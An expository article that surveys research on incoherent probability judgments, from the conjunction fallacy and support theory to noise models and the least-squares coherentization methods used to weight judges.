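# Making incoherent probability judgments coherent, and weighting judges by their coherence

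## Background: coherent judgments and accurate judgments

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Decision makers often ask a judge (a person or, lately, an AI model) for the probabilities of several related events, and the answers are often incoherent. Since the late 1970s, researchers have looked for ways to make such answers coherent. They have also argued over whether coherent judges are accurate.

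Suppose a judge gives 60% to rain tomorrow, 50% to no rain, and 55% to rain or snow. The chances of rain and no rain should total 100%, but here they total 110%. Rain or snow includes every case of rain, so it cannot be less likely than rain alone, yet the judge rates it five points lower. We can tell without waiting for tomorrow's weather that these numbers cannot all be right. It is harder to tell which are wrong. Cutting rain to 50% would fix both faults. Keeping rain at 60%, cutting no rain to 40%, and raising rain or snow to 65% would also fix them, but would leave a higher chance of rain.

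### The rules of probability

Work on coherence rests mostly on five rules.

1. Every probability lies between 0 and 1. An answer of 120% breaks this rule, and so does one of −5%.
2. The probabilities of a partition sum to 1. A partition is a list of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. If three people are in the running for a post and one of them must get it, chances of 50%, 30% and 20% are allowed, and chances of 50%, 40% and 30% are not. The smallest partition is an event and its negation: 60% for rain commits the judge to 40% for no rain.
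3. Mutually exclusive events add. If A and B cannot both happen, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). If a stranger has a 30% chance of being a bachelor and a 15% chance of being divorced or widowed, he has a 45% chance of being unmarried. Where A and B can both happen, the sum counts the overlap twice, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).
4. A conjunction cannot exceed its parts: P(A and B) is at most P(A), and at most P(B). With a 20% chance of drought next summer, the chance of a drought together with a poor harvest is 20% or less.
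5. Bayes' rule links conditional probabilities: P(A given B) = P(B given A) × P(A) / P(B).

The list is partly redundant. Andrey Kolmogorov published the standard axioms in 1933, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives an elementary version with three: no probability is negative, the set of all possibilities has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add. The rest follows from these. For example, a drought comes either with a poor harvest or without one. These two cases are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to the probability of drought, and since neither probability is negative, neither case can be more probable than drought itself.

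Bayes' rule comes from the definition of conditional probability, P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). By the same definition, P(A and B) = P(B given A) × P(A), and substituting this into the numerator gives the rule. People find it the hardest rule to apply in their heads. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave forecasters and students a well-known problem that requires it. Of women aged 40 who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who do not. How likely is cancer, given a positive result? Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive; of the other 9,900, about 950 test positive. So 80 of the roughly 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8%. A judge who accepts the three given figures and answers 75% has an incoherent set of probabilities,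 although 75% is a valid probability on its own.

A judge who breaks the rules of probability can lose money. Suppose the judge in the weather example treats the stated chances as fair prices, and so will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. A bookmaker sells the judge both tickets for $1.10, pays out $1 whatever the weather, and keeps 10 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) bases a measure of incoherence in AI forecasters on the same idea. Its example is a model that gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same presidential election.

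### Coherence without accuracy, and the reverse

The rules of probability constrain how probabilities relate to one another but mostly don't determine what each one should be. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, pointed out that people with different knowledge may properly give different probabilities to the same event, and that even for one person a correct value cannot always be determined. Random sampling is the exception. Because its correct probabilities can be determined, it is convenient for studying coherence and accuracy separately.

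Imagine a bag with 70 red and 30 blue marbles. Four judges look into it for a second, and each then estimates the chance that a marble drawn at random will be red and the chance that it will be blue. The correct answers are 70% and 30%.

| | Close to the correct values | Far from the correct values |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | Ruth: 70% red, 30% blue | Omar: 20% red, 80% blue |
| **Incoherent** | Inge: 72% red, 33% blue | Paul: 30% red, 95% blue |

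Someone who has never seen the bag can't tell whether Ruth's or Omar's answer is more accurate, since both add up to 100%. They might well reject Inge's answer, which adds up to 105%, and keep Omar's, which is much less accurate.

An incoherent total shows the minimum size of a judge's errors, but not the maximum. The correct chances total 100%, so if a judge's numbers total 105%, the errors must add up to at least 5 points. Inge's total is 105%, and her errors add up to exactly 5 points, because she is 2 points too high on red and 3 on blue. Paul's total of 125% implies at least 25 points of error, but his errors add up to 105. Omar's total doesn't imply any error, but his errors add up to 100 points.

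Psychologists have long scored people by both standards, which they call coherence and correspondence (accuracy), following Kenneth Hammond. In a 1996 passage reprinted in Dunwoody's *Introduction to the special issue* (2009), Hammond wrote that correspondence theorists study the empirical accuracy of a judgment however the judge arrived at it, while coherence theorists study its internal consistency whether or not it is accurate. He thought the field disagreed about human competence because people often look irrational when researchers test their coherence and well adapted when researchers test their accuracy. Later authors have stretched both terms, and *The uses and abuses of the coherence – correspondence distinction* (2015) argues that this has caused confusion.

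### Scoring accuracy

The Brier score, introduced in Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a red marble is drawn, Ruth's 70% for red scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 and Omar's 20% scores 0.64. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, so Paleka and colleagues dropped from their analysis any forecaster with an average above 0.25.

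On that same red marble, Inge's 72% gives a squared error of 0.078, which is lower than Ruth's, though Ruth had the chance exactly right. Over many draws, when the true chance is p and the judge says q, the squared error averages p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the randomness of the draw, which no judge can remove, and is 0.21 for this bag. The second comes from the judge's own mistake and is zero only when q equals p. Ruth therefore averages 0.2100 and Inge 0.2104. Squared error favours the judge with the right probability on average, but the advantage can be so small relative to the randomness that an evaluator would need a very large number of outcomes to detect it.

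Mean absolute error (MAE) is simpler. It is the average size of the gap between the stated values and the correct ones, without squaring. For Inge it is (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5 percentage points, or 0.025. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues scored their judges this way and remarked that there is no "correct" scoring rule, because the choice depends on how much worse a large mistake is than a small one. Suppose one judge misses by 5 points on each of two questions, while another is exactly right on one and misses by 10 on the other. Both have an MAE of 5 points, but the mean of the squared gaps is 0.0025 for the first judge and 0.005 for the second.

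MAE rewards exaggeration when judgments of chance events can be compared only with the outcomes. Over many draws from this bag, Ruth's honest 70% for red would have an average absolute error of 0.42, while a judge who always said 100% would have 0.30. This problem does not arise when the evaluator knows the correct probability or when the question has a settled answer, as a general knowledge question does.

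The usual way to combine several judges is the equal-weight average, the plain mean of their probabilities, which is also the benchmark for more sophisticated methods. The four judges' average is (70 + 20 + 72 + 30) / 4 = 48% for red and 59.5% for blue. Its MAE is 25.75 points, slightly lower than the mean of the four individual errors (26.25) but far higher than Ruth's or Inge's error.

The two averaged numbers also total 107.5%. Averaging does not remove incoherence, because the total of the averages equals the average of the judges' totals. One badly incoherent judge can therefore make the whole panel's averages incoherent. According to *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), plain averaging deserves its popularity but requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question, which real experts may not do.

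### When nobody has the answers yet

All these scores need an outcome or a correct value, and a decision-maker usually wants to know whom to trust before either exists. The wait may be short for an ordinary forecast, but for other questions it is very long or endless. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, were interested in how many lives various American policies would save during the COVID-19 pandemic. A government either imposes a mask mandate at a given moment or it does not, and nobody can count the deaths under the alternative, so a forecast of the mandate's effect cannot be checked against an outcome. Their example of a long-range question is how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) raises the same problem for forecasts of human extinction and similar catastrophes, where feedback is slow and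 the stakes are extreme.

Past performance is the obvious substitute, but it can be used only if someone kept records and the old questions resemble the new one. Paleka and colleagues note that before 2020 an evaluator would have found few past questions suitable for testing forecasts about pandemics. AI models pose a further difficulty because a model may have seen the answers to old questions in its training data, and outsiders often do not know what those data contained.

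Researchers have therefore tried several ways to assess judges without knowing the correct answers, such as asking them the same question twice. In a test that Mellers and colleagues describe, 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases based on real patients, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates for a repeated case were within 10 points of each other 62% of the time and more than 20 points apart 13% of the time. A doctor who gives the same case 80% and later 50% must be wrong at least once, but one who gives 80% both times may also be wrong.

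Karger and colleagues used another method, which they call reciprocal scoring. They split forecasters into separate groups and rewarded each forecaster for predicting the median forecast of the other group. In their experiment on questions that did resolve, forecasters rewarded this way were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes. For questions that never resolve, however, the method relies on forecasters with strong track records, so someone must already have scored their accuracy.

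By comparison, Collins and colleagues observe, a coherence check needs only two or more logically connected judgments, with no record of past performance and no separate test. An evaluator can ask for the chance that an event will happen, ask later for the chance that it will not, and score the pair the same day. The weakness, as Omar illustrates, is that someone who answers 50% to every question and 50% to its negation will always pass this check, even if they know nothing.

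Researchers have used the check in two ways. The first is to replace a judge's numbers with the nearest coherent set, a method developed between 1979 and 2006. Inge's two probabilities add up to 5 points too many, and subtracting 2.5 points from each gives 69.5% and 30.5%, half a point from the truth on each colour. The same correction leaves Paul far from the truth. The second is to decide how much to trust a judge, and experiments from 2008 onwards did this by giving coherent judges more weight in the average. Among the four judges of the marble bag, keeping only the two coherent ones, Ruth and Omar, lowers the panel's MAE only from 25.75 points to 25, because one of them is badly mistaken. Weighting by coherence helps to the extent that coherent judges also tend to know more, and researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about how often they do.

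## 1974 to 2020: why people's probabilities do not fit together

Psychologists found that people break the rules of probability in a few recurring ways, so averaging the answers of a large panel cannot be relied on to remove these errors as it would random slips. Researchers disagree about the causes, which matters in practice because an adjustment that corrects one kind of error can leave another in place.

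### The conjunction fallacy

Tversky and Kahneman ran their first tests of the conjunction rule in 1974. Their best-known problem describes a fictitious woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second statement cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 85% of the students chose it.

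They argued that people judge probability by representativeness, or how well a case matches a type. Linda resembles a feminist but not a bank teller, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" makes the description fit her better even though it narrows the possibilities. In a version with eight statements about Linda, some students ranked the statements by probability and others by how closely she resembled the typical member of each class. The two sets of average ranks correlated at .98. When the researchers removed the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

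Expertise in the subject did not prevent this error. Internists in the Boston area read about a patient with a blood clot in the lungs and ranked possible symptoms by how likely she was to have them. Shortness of breath is typical of the condition, and partial paralysis is very untypical. Across five problems of this kind, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the typical and untypical symptoms together as more likely than the untypical one alone. Training in statistics helped when the comparison was plain. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error.

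A panel can make the same error even if no member contradicts himself. At a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of participants, most of them professional analysts, for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their answers was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their mean was 0.47%. The added invasion supplies a cause for the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman also found that 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the error.

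Critics doubted that these answers were errors. "Probable" can have a looser meaning in ordinary speech than in mathematics. A reader who sees "bank teller" beside "bank teller and feminist" may also take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions of the question that should have prevented the second reading. When students rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, 82% still rated the conjunction higher. When the shorter statement became "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% did.

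Some experiments used bets to avoid the word "probable". Offered $10 if their choice turned out true, 56% of students bet on the feminist bank teller. In another problem, students picked a sequence and could win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with a green in front, which can occur only when the shorter one occurs too. Of those playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, which looks more like the die because it has more green.

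In 2002 Sides, Osherson and colleagues, in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, accepted that both doubts about the classic demonstrations were legitimate. They had people bet on statements that could only be read as conjunctions, and the fallacy was as frequent as under ordinary probability instructions. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, designed bets that discouraged the "bank teller but not a feminist" reading and still saw frequent violations. Misreading may therefore explain some of the errors, but not most of them. The rate of the fallacy varies widely across Tversky and Kahneman's tests, from 29% for the heart-attack question about two unrelated men to an average of 91% for the physicians, so a single incoherent answer reflects the question as well as the judge.

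### The unpacking effect

The conjunction fallacy concerns one event contained in another. In a related pattern, the unpacking effect, people give the parts of an event more total probability than the event itself. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) demonstrated this effect in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*. They gave 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University a description of a 67-year-old man admitted to hospital with a heart attack, and asked each physician to evaluate one of four prognoses.

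| Prognosis | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this admission | 14% |
| Survives the admission but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

The four prognoses form a partition, so their probabilities should total 100%. The observed total is a rough estimate, because about 13 doctors judged each prognosis, but its 95% confidence interval of 134% to 194% excludes 100%. Every group also gave its prognosis a higher probability than the frequency reported in the medical literature.

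A second experiment shows that the effect can distort judgments even when the probabilities add up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues described a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, and told them that their probabilities should total 100%. Half of the doctors judged gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others judged the same list with appendicitis and two further diagnoses added. "None of the above" averaged 50% on the short list, but the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together averaged 69% on the long one. The two diagnoses on both lists therefore received less, and gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Both sets of answers were coherent, so checking their totals would not have shown that the doctors' judgment of gastroenteritis depended on the length of the list.

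The doctors may have taken the question itself as a hint, reasoning that nobody would ask about a far-fetched outcome. Redelmeier and colleagues thought this might explain part of the effect but not all of it. The Tel Aviv doctors knew colleagues were judging other prognoses, and in non-medical experiments the effect appeared even when people knew the experimenter had picked the outcome at random.

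Forecasts of rare events can be even more inflated. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found unpacking effects among British analysts too, and describes two experiments that Mandel ran with undergraduates and published in 2005. He compared forecasts of terrorism with forecasts of terrorism by Al Qaeda and by people unconnected with Al Qaeda. On average, the forecasts for the two parts added up to 2.4 times the forecast for terrorism as a whole. If the overall forecast were 10%, for example, the two parts would total 24%.

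### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general account of these results on the idea that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to events as such. "Death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" are the same event, but the longer description brings more to mind. Each description has a support value, s, which stands for the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability that A holds rather than B is

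P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If "he will survive" has a support of 4 and "he will die" has a support of 1, the judged chances are 4/5 and 1/5. The theory implies that the judged chances of an event and its opposite always add up to 1, whatever their support values.

A judge's probabilities can total more than 100% once there are three or more possibilities. Suppose three candidates are competing for a post and each has a support of 2 when named. A judge who considers the first candidate compares her with "someone else". If the judge thought fully about both rivals, "someone else" would have a support of 4 and the first candidate would get 2/6, or 33%. But the vague phrase brings less to mind than the two names would, so its support may be only 3, and she gets 2/5, or 40%. If the judge treats the other two candidates in the same way, the three probabilities total 120%.

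Tversky and Koehler assumed that if an event H has parts H1 and H2, then s(H) ≤ s(H1 or H2), where s is support. Listing the parts therefore raises support or leaves it unchanged. They also assumed that the support of the list equals the sum of the supports of the parts. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed this second assumption in 1997, so that s(H) ≤ s(H1 or H2) ≤ s(H1) + s(H2). A list of both parts can therefore receive less support than the parts receive in total when people judge them one at a time.

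Redelmeier and colleagues tested the claim about opposites with the same heart patient. They asked half of 149 medical students at the University of Toronto for the probability that he would survive the admission and the other half for the probability that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. This rules out a simpler explanation of the 164%, that people overestimate the probability of whatever they are asked about, because the two averages would then total more than 100%.

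The assumption that listing parts never lowers support has exceptions. Students judged "death from a natural cause" less probable when the description listed unlikely natural causes. An unlikely example apparently draws attention away from the likely ones.

People's probabilities for two opposite possibilities do not always total 1 either. In 1999, Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz documented totals below 1 on questions where most people have little evidence either way, such as which of two liquids freezes at the higher temperature. People asked about one liquid find no good reason to favour it and give a low probability, and so do people asked about the other. Support theory cannot produce this result, because its formula depends only on the ratio between the two supports, so two equally weak supports should each give 50%. Mandel and colleagues list four other studies with totals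 below 1, and three in which pairs totalled 1, as support theory predicts. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 1 in their own experiments. They extended the theory so that people could treat the possibility they are asked about differently from its alternative.

### Noise and small samples

Support theory attributes the error to how people understand a description. In a later family of theories, people reason correctly about probability but have imperfect access to their evidence. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed a model of this kind in 2014. Their judge estimates the chance of sun by recalling past days and counting the sunny ones, but misreads each memory with a small probability d.

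Let d be 0.1 and suppose the judge recalls 100 days, of which 70 were sunny. He reads 63 of those correctly and misreads 7. He also misreads 3 of the 30 other days as sunny. His count is 66, so he says 66%. For a true probability P, the expected estimate is

P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d.

The errors do not cancel, because a common event has more occurrences that can be misread as non-occurrences, and a rare event has more non-occurrences that can be misread as occurrences. The formula leaves 50% unchanged and moves every other probability towards 50%. With d = 0.1, a true chance of 10% becomes 18% on average.

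If a partition has four possibilities with chances of .7, .1, .1 and .1, the average estimates are .66, .18, .18 and .18, which total 1.2. The average estimates for an event and its opposite always total 1, because one is too low by exactly as much as the other is too high. The first possibility, for example, gets .66 and its negation gets .34. In general, the estimates for n possibilities total 1 + (n − 2)d, where d is .1 in this example. The formula therefore predicts both the unpacking effect and the near-perfect totals for opposites.

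Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater derived the same formula in 2020 without assuming any misreading. In their model, the Bayesian sampler, a judge imagines a few cases and adjusts for the small sample. For example, someone who imagines eight days without rain would be rash to put the chance of rain at zero. The model therefore adds b imaginary cases in which the event happens and b in which it does not. If the event occurs in S of N imagined cases, the estimate is (S + b) / (N + 2b). In the rain example, b = 1 gives an estimate of 10%. The average estimate is again (1 − 2d)P + d, with d = b / (N + 2b), which here is 0.1.

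On this account, incoherence is a side effect of a sensible attempt to be accurate. With eight cases and a true chance of 70%, the plain proportion estimates that chance with a mean squared error of .026, compared with .018 for the adjusted estimate. The adjustment helps least with rare events, and at a true chance of 10% it raises the error from .011 to .014.

A habit of speech can produce the same numbers. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many people who write 50% on a questionnaire are using "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know", not one chance in two. Suppose eight judges out of ten give the true chances of .7, .1, .1 and .1, and two answer 50% to everything. The panel's averages are .66, .18, .18 and .18, the same as if all ten had the noise that Costello and Watts describe. Only the individual answers could distinguish the two explanations, since the habit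 produces a cluster of identical 50s and noise produces a spread.

### Experiments that separate the accounts

Averages of some combinations of judgments can distinguish noise from other causes of incoherence. Costello and Watts used the identity P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. Each of the four average estimates contains one d, and two are added and two subtracted, so the noise should cancel. In P(A and B) + P(A without B) − P(A) = 0, two terms are added and only one is subtracted, so one d should remain. The table gives an example for a place with cold and rainy days, with d = 0.1.

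| Event | True chance | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | .50 | .50 |
| Rain | .40 | .42 |
| Cold and rain | .30 | .34 |
| Cold or rain | .60 | .58 |
| Cold without rain | .20 | .26 |

The combination with two plus signs and two minus signs gives .50 + .42 − .34 − .58 = 0, and the other gives .34 + .26 − .50 = .10. When Costello and Watts asked students for probabilities of weather events like these, the first combination averaged close to zero, although individual answers varied widely. Theories in which each judgment is biased in its own way do not predict this. Researchers have since used such combinations to test language models.

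The conjunction fallacy is harder for the noise model to explain. With the same d for every event, the average estimate for "feminist bank teller" can come close to the average for "bank teller" but cannot exceed it. Random variation would then produce the fallacy at most about half the time, far below 85%. Costello and Watts therefore assumed somewhat more noise for compound events, since a person has two components to read. If the true chances are 2% for bank teller and 1.9% for feminist bank teller, noise of .10 and .15 gives average estimates of 11.6% and 16.3%, so the conjunction comes out higher. The extra noise hardly affects the balanced combination, which becomes −.01 in the weather example, too small a difference to detect in such noisy data. The model also accounts for the heart-attack problem. Most men who have had heart attacks are over 55, so the two probabilities are close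 together and noise easily reverses them. When the age belongs to another man, the probabilities are further apart and noise reverses them less often.

Support theory, however, better explains the effects of wording. Tversky and Kahneman had one group rate the statement that Linda is a bank teller, and another group rate the same statement with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added. The two statements describe the same event, but the average ratings were 3.3 and 3.9 out of 9. Support theory leads us to expect such a gap because it concerns descriptions of events, while misreading memories at a fixed rate does not explain it.

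The size of the unpacking effect is also evidence against noise as the only cause. In the formula, no average estimate can be lower than d. The Tel Aviv doctors gave death during the admission an average of 14%, so their d was at most .14, and their four prognoses could total at most 128%. They totalled 164%, with a confidence interval that excludes 128%. Similarly, with two parts and one level of noise, the average for the parts in Mandel's terrorism forecasts could total at most twice the average for the whole, but he found a ratio of 2.4. (A mean of ratios calculated person by person could exceed 2.) Noise may well contribute to both results, but something else, such as the neglect of unnamed alternatives, must account for the rest.

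When people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to less than 1, they contradict the original form of support theory, the noise model, the Bayesian sampler and the fifty-fifty habit. None of these can easily produce such totals without treating the event and its opposite differently, as Idson and colleagues did.

The noise model and the Bayesian sampler predict the same average judgments for simple events, conjunctions and disjunctions, so researchers have to use conditional probabilities to tell them apart. Suppose that out of 100 days 30 are cold and rainy, 20 cold and dry, 10 warm and rainy, and 40 warm and dry. The chance of cold given rain is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Under the noise model with d = 0.1, a judge reads 42 days as rainy and 27.4 as both cold and rainy, and answers about 65%. Under the Bayesian sampler, the judge imagines only rainy days, and the usual formula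 turns 75% into 70%. Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments that included conditional questions, and their model, the Bayesian sampler, fitted the average judgments better. The spread of individual answers did not show which model was better, because the result depended on how many cases the researchers assumed people imagine.

### What each account implies for repair

If noise or a small sample is the cause, an evaluator can correct the estimates by subtracting d from each and dividing by 1 − 2d, which moves them away from 50%. The evaluator can find d from any partition with n ≥ 3 members, since the total exceeds 1 by (n − 2)d. An event and its opposite can't be used to find d, because their estimates total 1 whatever d is, even though both are wrong. When a total is too high, the nearest coherent set is found by subtracting the same amount from every estimate, which removes only part of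 the error.

Support theory is less useful for correcting probabilities that people have already given. The excess depends on which alternatives the question named, so a correction fitted to one list of possibilities may not suit another. Redelmeier and colleagues recommended that doctors spell out broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, which changes the judgment before they record it.

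When a judge answers 50% to mean "I don't know", there is no underlying probability to recover. Stretching leaves the answer at 50%. Equal subtraction gives a reasonable result if the judge answered 50% for every event in a partition, because it spreads the probability evenly, turning four answers of 50% into four of 25%. But if the judge answered 50% for both an event and its opposite, the answers are already coherent, and we cannot use arithmetic to distinguish them from a considered judgment that the two are equally likely.

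The accounts also differ on which of two conflicting numbers to trust. The forecasters in Istanbul gave 0.14% to a suspension of relations and 0.47% to an invasion of Poland with a suspension. Averaging gives about 0.3% to each and more than doubles the estimate for suspension. If the invasion estimate was inflated because the story was vivid, averaging makes a sensible estimate for suspension worse. If the forecasters who considered suspension alone had not thought of an invasion of Poland, their 0.14% was too low and averaging improves it. Under the noise formula, estimates for rare events are too high, so both numbers should probably come down. The conjunction rule requires only that the suspension be at least as likely as the invasion and suspension together.

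## 1979 to 2006: replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent set

The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1954 that people can use probability theory to find conflicts among their opinions, but not to decide which opinion to change. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) quoted this complaint in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* and proposed a remedy, which a statistical journal published in 1979.

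### Stated probabilities as noisy measurements

Lindley and colleagues compared the judge to a surveyor. When a surveyor measures the angles and distances of a plot, each reading contains a small error, so the figures do not quite fit plane geometry. The surveyor then adjusts them until they do. Lindley and colleagues assumed that a judge has a coherent set of probabilities in mind but reports them with some error. However, a surveyor can measure the same distance many times and average the results, while a judge who is asked the same question again probably remembers the earlier answer.

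They developed two approaches. The internal approach aims to estimate the judge's own underlying probabilities. In the external approach, an investigator treats the judge's answers as evidence and works out what to believe about the event.

The internal approach requires an assumption about the errors. The simplest is that they are independent, follow a bell curve centred on zero, and have the same typical size for every question. If the investigator also has no strong prior view of the underlying probabilities, the best estimate is approximately the coherent set with the smallest sum of squared differences from the stated numbers.

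One subject estimated the chances that he would die of cancer, heart disease, stroke, another natural cause or an unnatural cause. His estimates totalled 83%, so the method added 3.4 points, a fifth of the missing 17, to each. Lindley and colleagues then let the typical size of the errors differ between estimates. They asked him for a range around each estimate and made larger changes to the estimates with wider ranges. They also tried assuming that errors have the same typical size in the log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is the stated probability. This assumption allows larger errors near 50% than near 0% or 100%, and it raised the five estimates by between 1 and 6 points.

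Making estimates coherent improves them most when the partition has few members. For a partition with n members, the adjustment multiplies the variance of each error by 1 − 1/n. This halves the variance for an event and its opposite, but reduces it by only a tenth for ten possibilities.

The external approach also requires a description of the judge's skill, meaning what the judge would probably say if the event were going to happen and if it were not. Suppose a judge gives an event 60% and its opposite 30%. The internal approach puts the judge's underlying probability at 65%. In an example from Lindley and colleagues, the investigator initially thinks the event as likely as not, and expects this judge to have a probability of around 73% in mind for events that will happen and around 27% for events that will not. The judge's answers are more typical of an event that will happen, so the investigator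 ends up at 77%. In the extreme case, if a forecaster always said 60% before a rainy day and 40% before a dry one, a listener who knew this could be certain of rain on hearing 60%.

Lindley and colleagues doubted that investigators could easily describe a judge's skill in this way, and most later work followed the internal approach, which needs less information. They also raised objections to their whole scheme. It has to assume that the investigator is coherent, because otherwise someone would have to reconcile the investigator's judgments too, and so on without end. Investigators could instead ask judges to resolve their own contradictions. Lindley and colleagues replied that an explicit model shows what information a reconciliation needs.

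The least-squares adjustment assumes that errors centre on zero, which fits poorly with Costello and Watts's noise model, where noise pulls estimates towards 50%. The adjustment turns that model's average estimates of .66, .18, .18 and .18 into .61, .13, .13 and .13. The three small estimates move closer to the true .1, and the large one moves further from the true .7. The sum of squared errors still falls by about half, from .021 to .011, so the method can be useful even when its assumption about errors is false.

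### The coherent approximation principle

Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001), in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, started from the view that people often know something about the chances of events but cannot express it coherently. They looked for the coherent probabilities nearest to a judge's estimates, and tested this on college students' estimates of the chances of simple and compound weather events. No student's estimates were coherent, but the procedure found coherent probabilities close to them, and these were reliably more accurate than the originals on the quadratic (Brier) score.

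Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, extended the idea to panels whose members may judge different but related events. Plain averaging of their estimates can produce incoherent probabilities even if every member is coherent. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, gives an example with three judges who each leave one question blank.

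| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .75 | .60 | – | .675 |
| B | .20 | – | .00 | .10 |
| A and B | – | .40 | .00 | .20 |

Each judge's answers are coherent, but the averages make "A and B" twice as likely as B alone. Osherson and Vardi's remedy is the coherent approximation principle (CAP). If the panel's stated probabilities are q₁, …, qₘ, CAP replaces them with the probabilities p₁, …, pₘ that minimize

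(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₘ − qₘ)²

subject to the condition that p₁, …, pₘ are coherent. To coherentize one judge's answers is to apply the same rule to that judge alone.

The incoherence score, written ι (iota), is the distance between the stated probabilities and the nearest coherent set. It is the square root of the minimized sum, and it is 0 if the stated probabilities are coherent.

Suppose a judge gives the four members of a partition .2, .3, .4 and .3, which total 1.2. Any coherent replacement must remove .2 in all. Squaring penalizes large changes heavily, so the cheapest way to do this is to remove the same amount, .05, from each number. The result is .15, .25, .35 and .25, and

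ι = √(.05² + .05² + .05² + .05²) = √.01 = .10.

Taking the whole .2 from the largest number would also give a coherent set, but one at a distance of .20.

For a partition of n members, ι = |total − 1| / √n, provided that the adjustment leaves no probability below 0. In the marble bag example, Inge scores .05/√2 = .035, Paul scores .177, and Ruth and Omar both score 0.

Subtracting the same amount from every probability can make one of them negative. If a judge gives three possibilities .1, .6 and .8, the total is 1.5, and subtracting a third of the excess from each would leave the first at −.067. The nearest coherent set is 0, .4 and .6, which sets the first to 0 and subtracts .2 from each of the others. This makes a possibility that the judge rated at 10% impossible. The score is √(.1² + .2² + .2²) = .30, slightly more than the .289 that the formula would give.

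When several judges estimate the same event, Predd and colleagues show that CAP can start from the average of their estimates, as long as each squared difference is multiplied by the number of judges who estimated that event. In the example of Alice, Bob and Chris, every event has two estimates, so B (.10) and "A and B" (.20) both move to their midpoint, .15, and A stays at .675. If three judges had estimated "A and B" and only one had estimated B, both would have moved to .175, which is closer to the average for "A and B".

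### The shape of the coherent set

Geometry explains why there is always exactly one nearest coherent set. If a judge estimates three events, the answers are the coordinates of a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, use the example of tomorrow being warm, being rainy, and being both. Only four outcomes are possible, and each is a corner of the cube:

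- warm and rainy: (1, 1, 1)
- warm and dry: (1, 0, 0)
- cold and rainy: (0, 1, 0)
- cold and dry: (0, 0, 0)

Any probability distribution over the four outcomes is a weighted average of these corners, so the coherent answers fill the tetrahedron with those corners, which takes up one-sixth of the cube. Each of its four faces corresponds to one rule. "Both" cannot be negative, it cannot exceed "warm", it cannot exceed "rainy", and "warm" plus "rainy" minus "both" cannot exceed 1.

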